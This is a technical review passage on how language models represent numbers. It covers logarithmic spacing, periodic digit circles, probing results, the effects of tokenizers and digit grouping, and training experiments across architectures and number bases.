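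Cacioli planned to check for periodic structure only if the linear, logarithmic and power-law predictions all fitted poorly. They never all did, so the check was not run. This is not evidence against periodic structure, because a good fit for size does not rule out smaller periodic components, especially with so few different units digits.

The study's linear probe for log size is also uninformative. It fitted the 26 numbers perfectly at every layer, but a probe with 4,096 coordinates can do that for almost any 26 labels. Cacioli acknowledges this and, because the study used the probe's direction for interventions, checked that the main direction of variation also tracked log size.

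The distances may also partly reflect how numbers look as text. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* found that models' similarity judgments blend numerical closeness with resemblance between digit strings. Between 1 and 1,000 the two often agree, since numbers of similar size tend to have the same length.

#### Why the spacing might be logarithmic

The usual explanation is efficient coding. A system with limited precision does best to separate common values more finely than rare ones, and small numbers are much more common in text than large ones. Cacioli counted about six million integers in web text and found that their frequency fell roughly as n^−0.77. If the spacing follows frequency this way, it should be approximately logarithmic.

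*Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models* reports a correlation that fits this explanation. Across nine models, those trained on text with relatively more large numbers had less compressed number lines, and models with less compressed number lines compared numbers more accurately. But the nine models were trained on only four corpora, so other differences between the corpora could account for the pattern.

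A power law also creates a possible confound. If frequency falls as a power of n, log frequency falls linearly with log n, so a direction that tracks token frequency would look just like a logarithmic magnitude direction. Cacioli tested this with 26 nouns matched to the numbers in probability. The distances between the nouns followed their meanings (correlations of 0.41–0.66) and had little relation to their frequency ranks (0.04–0.17), so frequency alone probably does not produce the number line.

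#### Geometry and comparison

Cacioli also asked the models to compare quantities in different forms, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Qwen answered 83.9% correctly, Llama 78.5% and Mistral 74.8%. Llama's accuracy was 75% when the larger quantity was 5% greater than the smaller, and 89% when it was three times as large. For Llama and Qwen, the ratio between the quantities predicted accuracy better than the difference did, as would be expected with a logarithmic number line. For Mistral, the difference was the better predictor, even though its hidden states had similar logarithmic spacing.

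On plain numerals such as 47 and 83, Llama scored 99.9%. Mistral scored 50.0% because it favoured one answer position regardless of the numbers, probably as a result of the prompt's wording. Cacioli instead concludes that Mistral lacks a working connection between its representation of size and its answers. This is doubtful because Mistral scored 86.3% when a short description mentioned the two quantities, and *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, also by Cacioli, reports at least 99.9% for it on comparisons of plain numerals.

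The base version of Llama 3 8B had a number line as logarithmic as the instruction-tuned version's, but it scored 50% on the mixed comparisons because it could not follow the instruction. The logarithmic spacing evidently forms before instruction tuning and is not enough by itself to make a model answer comparison questions.

### How one vector can support all three accounts

Zhu and colleagues' probes predicted log₂ n throughout, so their results conflict little with the logarithmic findings. Cacioli nevertheless treats those probes as favouring a linear scale and presents the logarithmic findings as resolving the conflict. The sinusoidal results are harder to reconcile with a number line, because they show more precision than a rough size signal could provide. A simple example shows how the same vector can contain both kinds of structure.

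Suppose the vector for each n from 1 to 999 has seven coordinates. The first is 10 · log₁₀ n, with an error of up to 0.2 that differs from number to number. The other six place n on value circles of periods 10, 100 and 1,000, each with radius 1. The next table gives the distance between 375 and several other numbers, leaving out the error in the first coordinate:

| Other number | Difference in size coordinate | Distance on period-10 circle | Distance on period-100 circle | Distance on period-1,000 circle | Total distance |
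|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.97 | 1.18 | 1.54 | 1.84 | 21.14 |
| 37 | 10.06 | 1.18 | 1.86 | 1.75 | 10.44 |
| 475 | 1.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.62 | 1.20 |
| 385 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| 380 | 0.06 | 2.00 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 2.03 |
| 376 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.62 |

A regression on log size would rely mostly on the first coordinate. An error of 0.2 there is about 4.7% of the number, so the prediction for 375 could fall between 358 and 393. The correlation over the whole range would be nearly perfect, but only a few predictions would round to the exact integer. Zhu and colleagues found this pattern.

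An analysis of distances between numbers from 1 to 1,000 would favour a logarithmic scale, because the size coordinate varies by up to 30, while two points on the same circle are never more than 2 apart. The size coordinate would also be the main direction in PCA.

A sinusoidal probe could ignore size and score each integer n by adding up cos(2π(n − 375)/T) over the three periods T. The correct number, 375, scores 3, and no other integer scores more than 2.81. The probe would therefore read 375 exactly, even though the circles contribute little to the distances between numbers of very different size.

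The example also implies that distances should stop following size when all the numbers are close together. In the table, 380 is more than three times as far from 375 as 385 is, because 385 has the same units digit and 380 has the opposite one. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* found that log distance matches hidden-state distance much less closely over a narrow range. For numbers from 70 to 130, the best rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.14 to 0.44 across six models, whereas Cacioli had found 0.93–0.96 for numbers from 1 to 1,000 at the best layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct.

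The correlation in the narrow range is weak partly because distance jumps at 100, so its weakness does not confirm that circles are responsible. Adding a fixed extra distance for pairs on opposite sides of 100 raised the best correlations to between 0.32 and 0.68, which still leaves much of the variation unexplained. To explain the rest, researchers would have to fit size, digit count and periodic terms together to hidden states for every integer in a range. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix does part of this but has no separate term for digit count.

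## Comparisons between tokenizers in released models

Most of the precise measurements so far come from models with a token for every integer up to 999. Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 have only ten number tokens, one for each digit, so their embeddings cannot show a period of 10, which would require comparing the vector for 7 with those for 17, 27 and 37. A probe for the units digit cannot be tested on these embeddings either, because each digit has only one example, and holding it out leaves none to train on for that digit.

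The ten digit embeddings could still form a ring with 9 next to 0, but that ring would represent only the digits and not the multi-digit numbers written with them. Researchers have to look for circular structure in multi-digit numbers in the hidden states.

### Digits in the two kinds of model

Levy and Geva's circular probes read numbers up to 2,000 about equally well in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, although the two models tokenize numbers differently. Mistral 7B splits 375 into digits, so the last token is already the units digit, and attention only has to copy the 3 and the 7 from earlier positions. Llama 3 represents 375 as a single token with no built-in connection to the tokens for 374 or 385. Its embedding for 375 can reflect the three digits only if the model learned them in training, which makes the Llama 3 result more surprising.

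Just over half of the numbers in that test have four digits, which weakens the contrast. Llama 3 splits a four-digit number such as 1999 into "199" and "9", so for these numbers it also had to bring information forward from an earlier token.

Gemma 2 2B, which also tokenizes numbers as single digits, gathers information about those digits in its early layers. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained small neural networks on the model's hidden states at the equals sign in sums of two three-digit numbers. At layer 5 of 26, these networks recovered each of the six input digits with 88–100% accuracy.

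Sun and colleagues also plotted the hidden states on their principal components and coloured them by the hundreds digit of the correct answer. The digits overlapped at layer 15 but formed clusters in a roughly circular layout at layer 25. This is weak evidence for a digit circle. The model is about to write the hundreds digit, so hidden states this close to the output may mainly reflect which digit token comes next. The sums also ran only from 200 to 999, so the hundreds digit was never 0 or 1. The other eight digits would form a horseshoe whether or not all ten form a circle.

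The probes gave similar results in Phi-3, which Sun and colleagues describe as having a different tokenization scheme. However, *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* lists the closely related Phi-3.5 among the models that split numbers into digits, so the Phi-3 results probably do not show that the finding holds for another kind of tokenizer.

Whether the tokenizer affects the neurons that do the arithmetic depends on how one counts their circuits. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found groups of MLP neurons that each handle one decimal place of a sum in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B, all of which have multi-digit tokens. They reported similar pathways in Gemma 2 9B, which has single-digit tokens, and concluded that such circuits exist whatever the tokenizer. In 2026, Baeumel and colleagues summarized the same work differently,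 saying that models with multi-digit tokens develop three position-specific circuits while models with single-digit tokens develop only one.

The later summary is consistent with how the models generate numbers, since Gemma 2 outputs one digit per step and could reuse the same neurons each time. But its input is also split into single digits, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of digit-wise input from those of digit-wise output.

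### Numbers longer than one token

Models with three-digit tokenizers also have to combine tokens to represent numbers above 999. At the last token of a long number, the sinusoidal probes in *Language models learn universal representations of numbers* could recover the preceding token almost perfectly, but not tokens much further back. The test used BBC articles published after the models' training cutoff or release, with the numbers replaced by ones two to six tokens long.

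The probes were compared with TunedLens, a general-purpose tool for reading hidden states. For each layer, TunedLens learns a simple transformation that imitates all the remaining layers, to show what the model would output if it stopped there. TunedLens recovered number tokens no more than two positions back, and then only about half the time, but it recovered some non-number tokens from five positions back. TunedLens alone would therefore suggest that the model retains less of a long number than of ordinary text.

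The gap may come partly from the probes' training targets, as well as from the sinusoidal shape of the better probe. The researchers trained that probe to identify the preceding token, whereas TunedLens learns to predict the model's coming output, and a model seldom needs to output the previous part of a number again. Comparing the sinusoidal probe with an ordinary linear classifier trained to identify the preceding token would show how much the sine waves contribute. Still, an accuracy of 99% among a thousand candidates is good evidence that the preceding token is readable.

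The probe may also recover the parts of a number from a hidden state that doesn't combine them into a single value. For example, when 12345 is split into "123" and "45", the probe can recover "123" at the last token. To get the value, the model must also encode that "45" has two digits, which means 123 is the number of hundreds.

Fu and colleagues tested something closer to the whole number. They trained linear probes for remainders on numbers up to 999,999, using the last token's hidden state at a middle layer. The table gives κ in percent:

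| Model | mod 7 | mod 10 | mod 100 | mod 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | −1.2 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | −1.8 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.1 | 98.1 | 96.3 | 88.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.2 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 92.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.5 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 92.1 |
| Mamba 2.8B | 2.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | −0.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.7 |

The last token often determines the remainder, although Fu and colleagues call this a harder test than reading single-token numbers because the last token does not determine n. Llama 3 splits 123456 into "123" and "456", and 456 is the remainder mod 1,000. If the test numbers were spread evenly up to 999,999, 90% of them would have six digits and end in a group of three. Another 9% would have five digits and end in a group of two, which gives the remainder mod 100. A probe using only the last token could then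 reach about 90% for mod 1,000 and 99% for mod 100. Llama 3 8B scores 92.1% and 98.5%, so its results are little evidence that the first token's digits have reached the last position.

The scores for GPT-2 are probably more informative. Its byte pair vocabulary splits numbers irregularly, and when a number ends in a token of one or two digits, its remainder mod 1,000 also depends on the previous token. A κ of 98% or 99% would then require the model to carry information about the previous token's digits to the last token.

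The remainder mod 7 always depends on the whole number. Since 1,000 is one less than a multiple of 7, 123456 has the same remainder as 456 − 123 = 333, namely 4. No model did appreciably better than chance. A linear probe would also fail if the hidden state held the two parts separately, so the first token's value may still be present. Fu and colleagues also report that the remainders mod 10,000 are separable, which for a six-digit number requires the last digit of Llama 3's first token, but they give no scores.

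None of the seven models in the table has a single-digit tokenizer. Testing one that does, such as Mistral 7B or Gemma 2, would be more revealing. The last token in those models gives only the remainder mod 10, so a good score for mod 100 would mean that attention had brought in another digit.

### Extra distance at 10 and 100

The tokenizer could also explain the extra distance that Cacioli found between numbers on opposite sides of 10 or 100, since numbers gain a token at those points in most of the six models, though not in Llama 3. To measure the effect at 10, Cacioli averaged the hidden states of each number from 4 to 20 over four short sentences. Adding a fixed extra distance to a prediction based on log size improved the fit at every layer in the main analysis. The distance from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times the average distance between other neighbouring numbers.

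The next table shows how much the extra distance improved the rank correlation between predicted and measured distances. For the boundary at 100, the numbers ranged from 70 to 130.

| Model | Tokens for 9 and 10 | Improvement at 10 | Improvement at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1 and 1 | 0.023 | 0.319 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 and 1 | 0.032 | 0.305 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 and 2 | 0.035 | 0.162 |
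| Mistral 7B | 2 and 3, with a token for the space | 0.060 | 0.268 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1 and 2 | 0.063 | 0.279 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 2 and 3, with a token for the space | 0.087 | 0.476 |

Cacioli concludes that a change in the written form is enough to produce the jump and that an extra token amplifies it. The results at 10 fit this, since the two versions of Llama 3 improved least, but the results at 100 do not, since Llama 3 improved more than Qwen, Mistral and Gemma even though it has single tokens for both 99 and 100. Cacioli writes in one passage that the token count changes at 100 in every model, but this is not true of Llama 3.

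The results at 100 are better evidence than those at 10 that Llama 3 has a jump. As a control, Cacioli gave the models an ordered list of made-up words and tested for extra distance at the same place in the order. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the improvement was 0.012, about half of what real numbers gave at 10. Real numbers gave a far larger improvement at 100. This is partly because log size varies little between 70 and 130, which leaves more for a boundary to explain, but the same analysis around 150 gave an improvement of only 0.017.

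The meaning of "written form" is less clear for Llama 3, which never receives the characters. It can learn about the lengths of "9" and "10" only from how text uses them. People may use one-digit and two-digit numbers in different contexts. The tokenizer adds another difference because it groups digits in threes from the left. The token "9" can therefore also end numbers with four or seven digits, "10" can end numbers with five or eight, and only a three-digit token can begin a longer number. Tokens of equal length occur in similar positions, which could make their vectors more similar even when the token count stays the same. Cacioli suggests splitting the same numbers with a different vocabulary as a stronger control, which would help test that explanation.

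### Grouping from the left or the right

The direction of grouping determines whether the parts of two numbers line up when a model adds them. Singh and Strouse give the example 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536:

| Grouping | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 830 · 208 · 0 | 352 · 945 · 6 | 118 · 315 · 36 |
| From the right | 8 · 302 · 080 | 3 · 529 · 456 | 11 · 831 · 536 |

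With digits grouped in threes from the right, the model can add 8,302,080 and 3,529,456 one group at a time: 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831 and 8 + 3 = 11. In other sums, a group's total may reach 1,000, and the model then has to drop the thousand and carry a 1 to the next group. Apart from the carry, this is addition mod 1,000, for which circles with periods that divide 1,000 would be useful.

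Grouping digits from the left misaligns the tokens of the sum with those of the numbers added, because the sum has one more digit. The first parts give 830 + 352 = 1182, or 1183 after the carry from the middle parts. The answer's first token holds only 118, so the 3 begins the second token, followed by two digits from the middle parts.

Singh and Strouse tested how the direction of digit grouping affects addition in the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose tokenizer groups digits from the left. They forced grouping from the right by writing the numbers with commas. On sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, this raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Other separators, such as #, worked about as well, so familiarity with commas was not the main reason for the improvement.

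For GPT-3.5, nearly all of the difference came from sums with more digits than either of the numbers being added. Without commas, it got 8.25% of these right. Its wrong answers almost always had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. In the example, the fourth digit is the 3 that has to move into the second token.

Both models are outdated, but the direction of grouping still matters. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) grouped the digits of ten-digit numbers from the right by changing the tokens directly, without adding separators. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did better at arithmetic with this grouping, even though its own tokenizer groups from the left. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) found that some more recent models were at least as accurate with commas as with plain digits.

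In the same comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro did consistently worse when the numbers had any formatting. It was the only model tested whose tokenizer encodes each digit as a separate token. Commas cannot improve the grouping for such a model, which would explain the lack of improvement but not the decline. With only one such model, the comparison cannot show that the tokenizer caused the decline.

The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* cites Singh and Strouse as the reason for grouping digits from the right throughout training. This can slow tokenization, because the tokenizer must find the end of a number before it can split the beginning. An early version took minutes to process single documents with very long strings of digits, and the developers fixed this partly by capping each string at 510 digits. A model that writes numbers this way has a similar difficulty, because its first token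 depends on the length of the whole number. To produce 11831536, it must start with "11" instead of "118".

### Other differences between the models

Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B also differ in training text and procedure, so similar results in the two are easier to interpret than different ones. If digits are equally readable in both, readability does not require a digit-by-digit tokenizer.

Researchers often overlook the tokenizer when they compare models on numerical reasoning. Baeumel and colleagues examined 120 papers on the subject from major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Only 11 mentioned how the models split numbers, while 83 compared models with single-digit and multi-digit tokens without noting the difference. Another 20 used only one kind of model, and the tokenizers in the remaining 6 could not be determined.

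In 2024, Singh and Strouse proposed comparing number tokenizers directly by training the same architecture on the same data with each one. They also pointed out that a fair comparison is hard to define. Three-digit tokens reduce the number of tokens in a text, so two models with different tokenizers trained on the same number of tokens will have been trained on different amounts of text.

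## Training experiments that vary the text, the architecture and the tokenizer

Fu and colleagues trained their own models from random weights and changed one factor at a time, which avoided the difficulties of comparing released models. Their baseline is a 12-layer transformer with 320 million parameters, trained on about 10 billion tokens of educational web text with the Llama 3 tokenizer. Its input and output embeddings are tied, so the model uses the same vector to represent "375" in the input and to score it as a possible next token.

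The transformer that did much better than the plain LSTM had a κ of 96.1% for parity and 85.4% for the units digit. Linear probes reached only 63.5% for mod 5 and 34.9% for mod 4, and stayed near chance for mod 3, 7 and 9.

The score for mod 5 is surprisingly low, given that the units digit determines the remainder mod 5. A κ of 85.4% means the probe got the units digit right for 87% of held-out numbers. Converting those digits to remainders would give a κ of about 84% for mod 5, but a linear probe can't make that conversion. It has to put numbers ending in 2 and numbers ending in 7 in one class, but those digits are opposite each other on a digit circle, so their average is the centre. The same is true of every other such pair. The mod 5 probe therefore depends on the signal at periods 5 and 2.5, while the units-digit probe can also use periods 10, 10/3 and 2. The signal at periods 5 and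 2.5 was probably still weak in this small model, since the released models score above 98% on both probes.

The power at periods 2, 5 and 10 and the accuracy of the probes for remainders rose together, smoothly, throughout training, without the sudden jump that Nanda and colleagues saw in modular addition. Fu and colleagues attribute the smooth rise to the variety of the text, which gives the model no fixed set of examples to memorize first.

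### Altering the training text

To find out which information in the text makes digits readable, Fu and colleagues kept the model fixed and removed information in four ways:

- They cut each sequence into segments with at most one, two or eight number tokens, and let each token attend only to its own segment.
- They cut each sequence into separate windows of 2, 4, 8 or 64 tokens, compared with 1,024 in the baseline.
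- They kept every word in place but replaced the numbers with a run of numbers from other documents, in their original order.
- They replaced each number token with a random draw from the overall frequencies of number tokens.

| Training text | κ for the units digit | Held-out numbers right |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.4% | 87% |
| At most 8 numbers per segment | 77.2% | 79% |
| 64-token windows | 72.0% | 75% |
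| At most 2 numbers per segment | 53.0% | 58% |
| 8-token windows | 51.7% | 57% |
| 4-token windows | 47.4% | 53% |
| At most 1 number per segment | 45.0% | 51% |
| 2-token windows | 40.6% | 47% |
| Numbers swapped between documents | 28.8% | 36% |
| Numbers redrawn from overall frequencies | Chance | About 10% |

The Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 remained after all of these changes, including the random draws. The tied embeddings may explain this. When numbers are random, a model can do no better than predict each number's overall frequency. Its score for a number n is the dot product of the hidden state with v(n), and the predicted probabilities are correct if this score equals the logarithm of n's frequency plus a constant. A single direction in the embeddings is enough for that. The components along this direction have the same peaks as the token frequencies, but nothing in training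 moves the embedding of 377 closer to that of 907, which has the same last digit.

Readable digits require more information, which the model can get from several sources. With two-token windows, it can learn only which tokens are adjacent, such as "50" before a percent sign or "199" before "5" in a year. This alone let the probe read almost half of the units digits. When the numbers came from other documents, the surrounding words didn't help, but the order of the numbers still helped a little, because lists, page ranges and dates put related numbers close together.

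The table doesn't show how much each kind of information contributes, because the alterations overlap. Segments with a single number are also much shorter than the original sequences, and short windows contain fewer numbers. Limiting each segment to one number token also splits long numbers, so 12345 is cut between "123" and "45". Swapping numbers between documents can replace those two tokens with parts of unrelated numbers. The results do support Fu and colleagues' conclusion that the words around a number, the other numbers nearby and the wider context all help.

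### Architecture and optimizer

Next, Fu and colleagues kept the original text and changed the model. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recurrent models that, like Mamba, use a running summary instead of attention. The researchers trained these models and the transformer with two optimizers. AdamW scales the step for each weight according to that weight's recent gradients, while Muon adjusts a whole weight matrix at a time and evens out the update across directions. The table gives κ for the units digit:

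| Model | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| LSTM with residual connections | – | 39% |

The two newer recurrent models came close to the transformer, so readable digits don't require attention. Their Fourier spectra were also nearly identical to the transformer's under both optimizers. The LSTM did much worse than the others, even with residual connections, but it is also smaller.

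Neither optimizer is better for every architecture. Muon affects the embeddings only indirectly, because Fu and colleagues used it only for the weight matrices inside the layers and trained the embeddings with AdamW at the same learning rate in both columns of the table. The transformer's 13-point gain must therefore come from how its other layers learned, which changed the training signal that reached the embeddings. They list one learning rate for each optimizer, so a different choice might change the ranking. The averages also appear to cover repeated probes of one trained model, not repeated training runs, so a gap of three or four points may not mean much.

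Word embeddings trained on the same text did worse than these models. Word2vec reached a κ of 29.3%, and PPMI, a simpler method that records how much more often than chance two words occur together, reached 27.1%. Even the transformer with two-token windows did better, at 40.6%. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to next-token prediction, which they say extracts more from the same text. Word order may be part of the reason, since word2vec normally ignores whether a neighbour comes before or after a number.

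### Addition with one token or several

Digits can also become readable in models that never train on ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from random weights on addition alone, so the way people use numbers could not influence the result. Training used 3 billion tokens of problems of the form a + b = c, and the models learned to predict only the answer. One set of problems had numbers of up to nine digits, which take up to three tokens each. The other contained every pair of numbers with a sum of at most 999, so each number and sum was a single token.

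Addition in three-digit groups from the right is addition mod 1000 apart from the carry. In 375,648 + 120,977, for example, the last groups give 648 + 977 = 1625, so the last token of the answer is 625 and 1 carries over. In general, if aᵢ, bᵢ and cᵢ are the groups in position i, counted from the right, then

cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + γᵢ) mod 1000,

where γᵢ is the carry from the group to the right, either 0 or 1. The sums wrap around at 1,000 even though nobody set the model a modular problem.

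Single-token sums never exceed 999, so they never wrap around. As Fu and colleagues point out, these addition problems are consistent with both addition mod 1000 and addition mod 1111.

Whether sums wrap around at 1000 affects which waves a model can use. Suppose the model scores each candidate answer c by cos(2πf(a + b − c)), as Nanda and colleagues' model did for several frequencies f. If sums wrap around, the correct c is either a + b or a + b − 1000, and the wave peaks at both only if 1000f is a whole number. If sums never wrap around, any frequency works, including one with a period of 7.3.

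The results match this difference. On nine-digit problems, models trained with either optimizer improved smoothly at addition and developed sharp Fourier peaks, with near-perfect κ for mod 2, 5 and 10. On three-digit problems, κ stayed near chance for every modulus, and a circular probe correctly read only 11% of units digits. With Muon, the Fourier peaks fell at frequencies unrelated to periods 2, 5 and 10. With AdamW, one run suddenly began to solve new problems after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, while another never did.

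The wraparound alone doesn't explain why the periods are 2, 5 and 10, since a wave with seven cycles per thousand numbers would also fit. Fu and colleagues argue that addition mod 1000 raises Φ_1000, the power at the harmonics of period 1,000, and therefore the power at every period that divides 1,000. But with 1,000 number tokens, each remainder mod 1000 belongs to only one number, so Φ_1000 is the total power at all frequencies above zero, which is also high for a plain number line.

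A more likely reason is that the last digit is easier to learn than the full answer. The units digit of 648 + 977 depends only on 8 and 7, one of 100 possible pairs of digits, whereas the full answer depends on one of a million possible pairs of tokens. A model that has learned the 100 digit pairs can rule out nine tenths of the possible answers.

The direction of grouping may help too. The formula holds only if the groups line up, but Llama 3's tokenizer groups digits from the left. In 1234 + 56 = 1290, it splits 1234 into "123" and "4", and 1290 into "129" and "0". To get the final "0", the model must add 4 to the last digit of the token "56". If the addition models used this grouping unchanged, they had to extract single digits from longer tokens in many of their problems.

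#### The same problems with two tokenizers

The nine-digit and three-digit experiments also differ in the number of problems. Only about 500,000 pairs have a sum of at most 999, and the models trained on each pair roughly a thousand times, so they could memorize the answers. To hold the problems constant, Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition with two tokenizers. One splits numbers into groups of up to three digits, and the other gives most numbers a single token. Only the model with three-digit groups developed the peaks and the readable remainders.

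This makes a shortage of problems an unlikely explanation, but the model may have had too little training on each token to learn any structure. A tokenizer with a token for every number up to six digits needs a million number vectors, and each gets far less training than it would if there were only a thousand.

A cleaner test would keep the thousand single tokens and make the sums wrap around at 1000, so that 648 + 977 = 625. If the wraparound is what matters, the remainders should become readable. If they don't, the cause is probably the carries or the grouping of digits.

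### Other number bases

To test whether periods 2, 5 and 10 come from the decimal system, Fu and colleagues also trained models on six-digit addition in bases 10, 15 and 16. Probes perfectly recovered remainders mod 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and mod 3, 5 and 15 in base 15, so the periods depend on the base. In base 16, the peaks fell at seemingly arbitrary frequencies, and the probes did no better than chance.

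They explain the failure in base 16 with the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Since 2 and 5 have no common factor, each remainder mod 10 corresponds to exactly one pair of remainders mod 2 and mod 5. For example, 7 is the only digit that is 1 mod 2 and 2 mod 5. A model can therefore add mod 10 by adding mod 2 and mod 5 separately. The number 15 splits into 3 and 5 in the same way, but 16 is 2⁴ and has no such split. On this view, training in base 16 gives the model too little incentive to learn even the remainder mod 2.

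Parity is still a smaller problem within addition mod 16, because a sum is odd exactly when one of the two numbers is odd and the other is even. Knowing the parity would rule out half the candidates for the digit, and remainders mod 4 and 8 would narrow them further. The lack of coprime factors means only that no set of smaller remainders identifies the digit completely.

The explanation also fits poorly with the decimal results. If groups of three digits line up, addition in base 10 is the same task as addition in base 1,000, since the model's input doesn't show the digits inside a token. The theorem splits 1,000 into 8 and 125, which are powers of 2 and 5 and can't be split again. If a model can learn parity from addition mod 8, the lack of a further split can't explain its failure to learn parity from addition mod 16.

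A model can learn periodic features even when the modulus is prime, as Nanda and colleagues' model did when trained on addition modulo 113. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the theory to sums of more than two numbers modulo a prime and reports similar features in one-layer transformers.

The model in base 16 may therefore have learned waves that the probes could not detect. Suppose its tokens hold three digits each, which gives 4,096 tokens, and one of its waves completes seven cycles over that range. Even and odd numbers are then each spread evenly around the whole circle. Both groups have their average at the centre, so a linear probe can't read parity, although the wave is well suited to addition mod 4096. Its peak would also seem to be at an arbitrary frequency. Fu and colleagues don't report whether the model learned to add or how they grouped digits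 into tokens in bases 15 and 16. The grouping matters because single-token numbers would be enough to explain the failure.

Experiments on other tasks suggest that transformers have no general problem with powers of two. In the Collatz sequence, the next number is n/2 if n is even and 3n + 1 if it is odd. *Transformers know more than they can tell* (2025) trained transformers on this sequence in many bases, and bases 2, 8, 24 and 32 gave the best results. Models with odd bases learned to classify numbers by their remainders mod powers of two, even though the last digit doesn't reveal parity in an odd base. Yet only 8 of 108 models trained to convert numbers between bases reached 98% accuracy, and in all 8 cases one base was a multiple of the other.

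Carries can also make some bases harder than others. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) trained transformers on maps built from 3n + 1 and 5n + 1. With 5n + 1, bases 10 and 20 needed the fewest training examples, while bases 6 and 12 lost the advantage they had with 3n + 1. These differences followed a measure of how carries spread in each map, not whether the base was divisible by 3. But carries are unlikely to explain the failure in base 16, because two random digits produce a carry almost as often in base 10 (45%) as in base 15 (46.7%) or base 16 (46.9%).

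With only three bases, many explanations remain possible. The following bases would help to separate them:

| Base | Factors | If coprime factors are necessary | If any smaller remainder can be learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 · 3 | No readable remainders | Remainders mod 3 readable |
| 25 | 5 · 5 | No readable remainders | Remainders mod 5 readable |
| 12 | 4 · 3 | Remainders mod 3 and 4 readable | Remainders mod 2, 3, 4 and 6 readable |
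| 14 | 2 · 7 | Remainders mod 2 and 7 readable | Remainders mod 2 and 7 readable |
| 13 | Prime | No readable remainders | No smaller remainders to learn |

Bases 9 and 25 are the most informative because the two accounts predict opposite results for them. Base 14 tests both accounts, and a failure there would suggest that the success of bases 10 and 15 has some other cause.

The number of tokens should stay about the same across bases because it could affect the results. *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (2025) compared bases 999, 1000, 1013 and 1279, partly to separate the effect of a base's factors from that of its size, since 1013 is a prime close to 1000. A similar experiment could compare addition in bases 1000, 1013 and 1024, with one token per digit. If a model learned readable parity in base 1024, which, like 16, is a power of 2, the lack of coprime factors could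 not explain the failure in base 16. Each base would need several training runs and a report of how well the models add.

### Giving a new model pretrained embeddings

None of these experiments shows that readable digits help a model to calculate. Fu and colleagues began to test this by training two of their text models further on addition. The model trained on the original text learned six-digit and nine-digit addition much faster than the one trained on text with randomly drawn numbers. But the second model's training text never had numbers in a meaningful context, so its later layers may also have been less prepared for addition.

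Zhou and colleagues had earlier tested the effect of pretrained embeddings separately from that of the other pretrained weights. They trained the small version of GPT-2 on questions that add two numbers up to 260. Starting from random weights, the model answered 53.95% of held-out questions correctly. When they gave it GPT-2's pretrained embeddings, kept those fixed and trained all the other weights from random values, it learned much faster and reached 100% in each of five runs.

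The larger GPT-2 XL depended less on pretraining. Trained from random weights, it got 94.44% right, compared with 99.74% for the pretrained version after further training on addition. The errors of the model trained from random weights were often off by one, as expected if it tracked the size of the answer but not the last digit. All the numbers and sums in this task were single tokens, so this model's lack of short-period peaks agrees with Fu and colleagues' results on three-digit addition.

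The transplant shows that pretrained embeddings contain something very useful for addition, but this may not be the periodic part, because the embeddings also contain information about the sizes of numbers and the words in the questions. In addition, one small model had fixed embeddings while the other could change its own, which may have made it easier for the second to memorize the training problems. Testing fixed random embeddings would show how much of the gain comes from freezing, and removing the waves of periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 from the pretrained embeddings would show how much depends on those periods.

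The later paper *Language models learn universal representations of numbers* found that number representations are broadly interchangeable across model families in many settings, which suggests that such transplants can also work between models.

### Encodings with the structure built in

Researchers can also test whether circles are useful by building them into a model by hand. *FoNE* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2025) replaces each number with a single token whose vector contains one sine and one cosine for every decimal place. The periods are 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, so the input consists of value circles. For 375, the angles are 180, 270 and 135 degrees. The output uses digit circles instead. Each digit of the answer has its own plane, where the model picks the nearest of ten evenly spaced points.

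On addition with six-digit decimals, models with this encoding needed 6,400 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, while models with ordinary tokens needed 409,600. This difference can't be attributed to the circles alone, because the encoding also puts each number into one token and produces all the digits of the answer at once. A fairer comparison used a single token that holds the digits as plain values, such as (5, 6, 7) for 567. Its best accuracy was 99.3% after 100 passes through the data, which the circular encoding exceeded after six.

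Zhou and colleagues also tried adding periods 2 and 5 to period 10. This made almost no difference, and both versions got every addition problem right. With period 5 alone, accuracy on addition fell below 2%, because the model couldn't distinguish 2 from 7. For this task at least, a model with clean circles of period 10 doesn't benefit from the extra peaks at periods 2 and 5 found in pretrained models.

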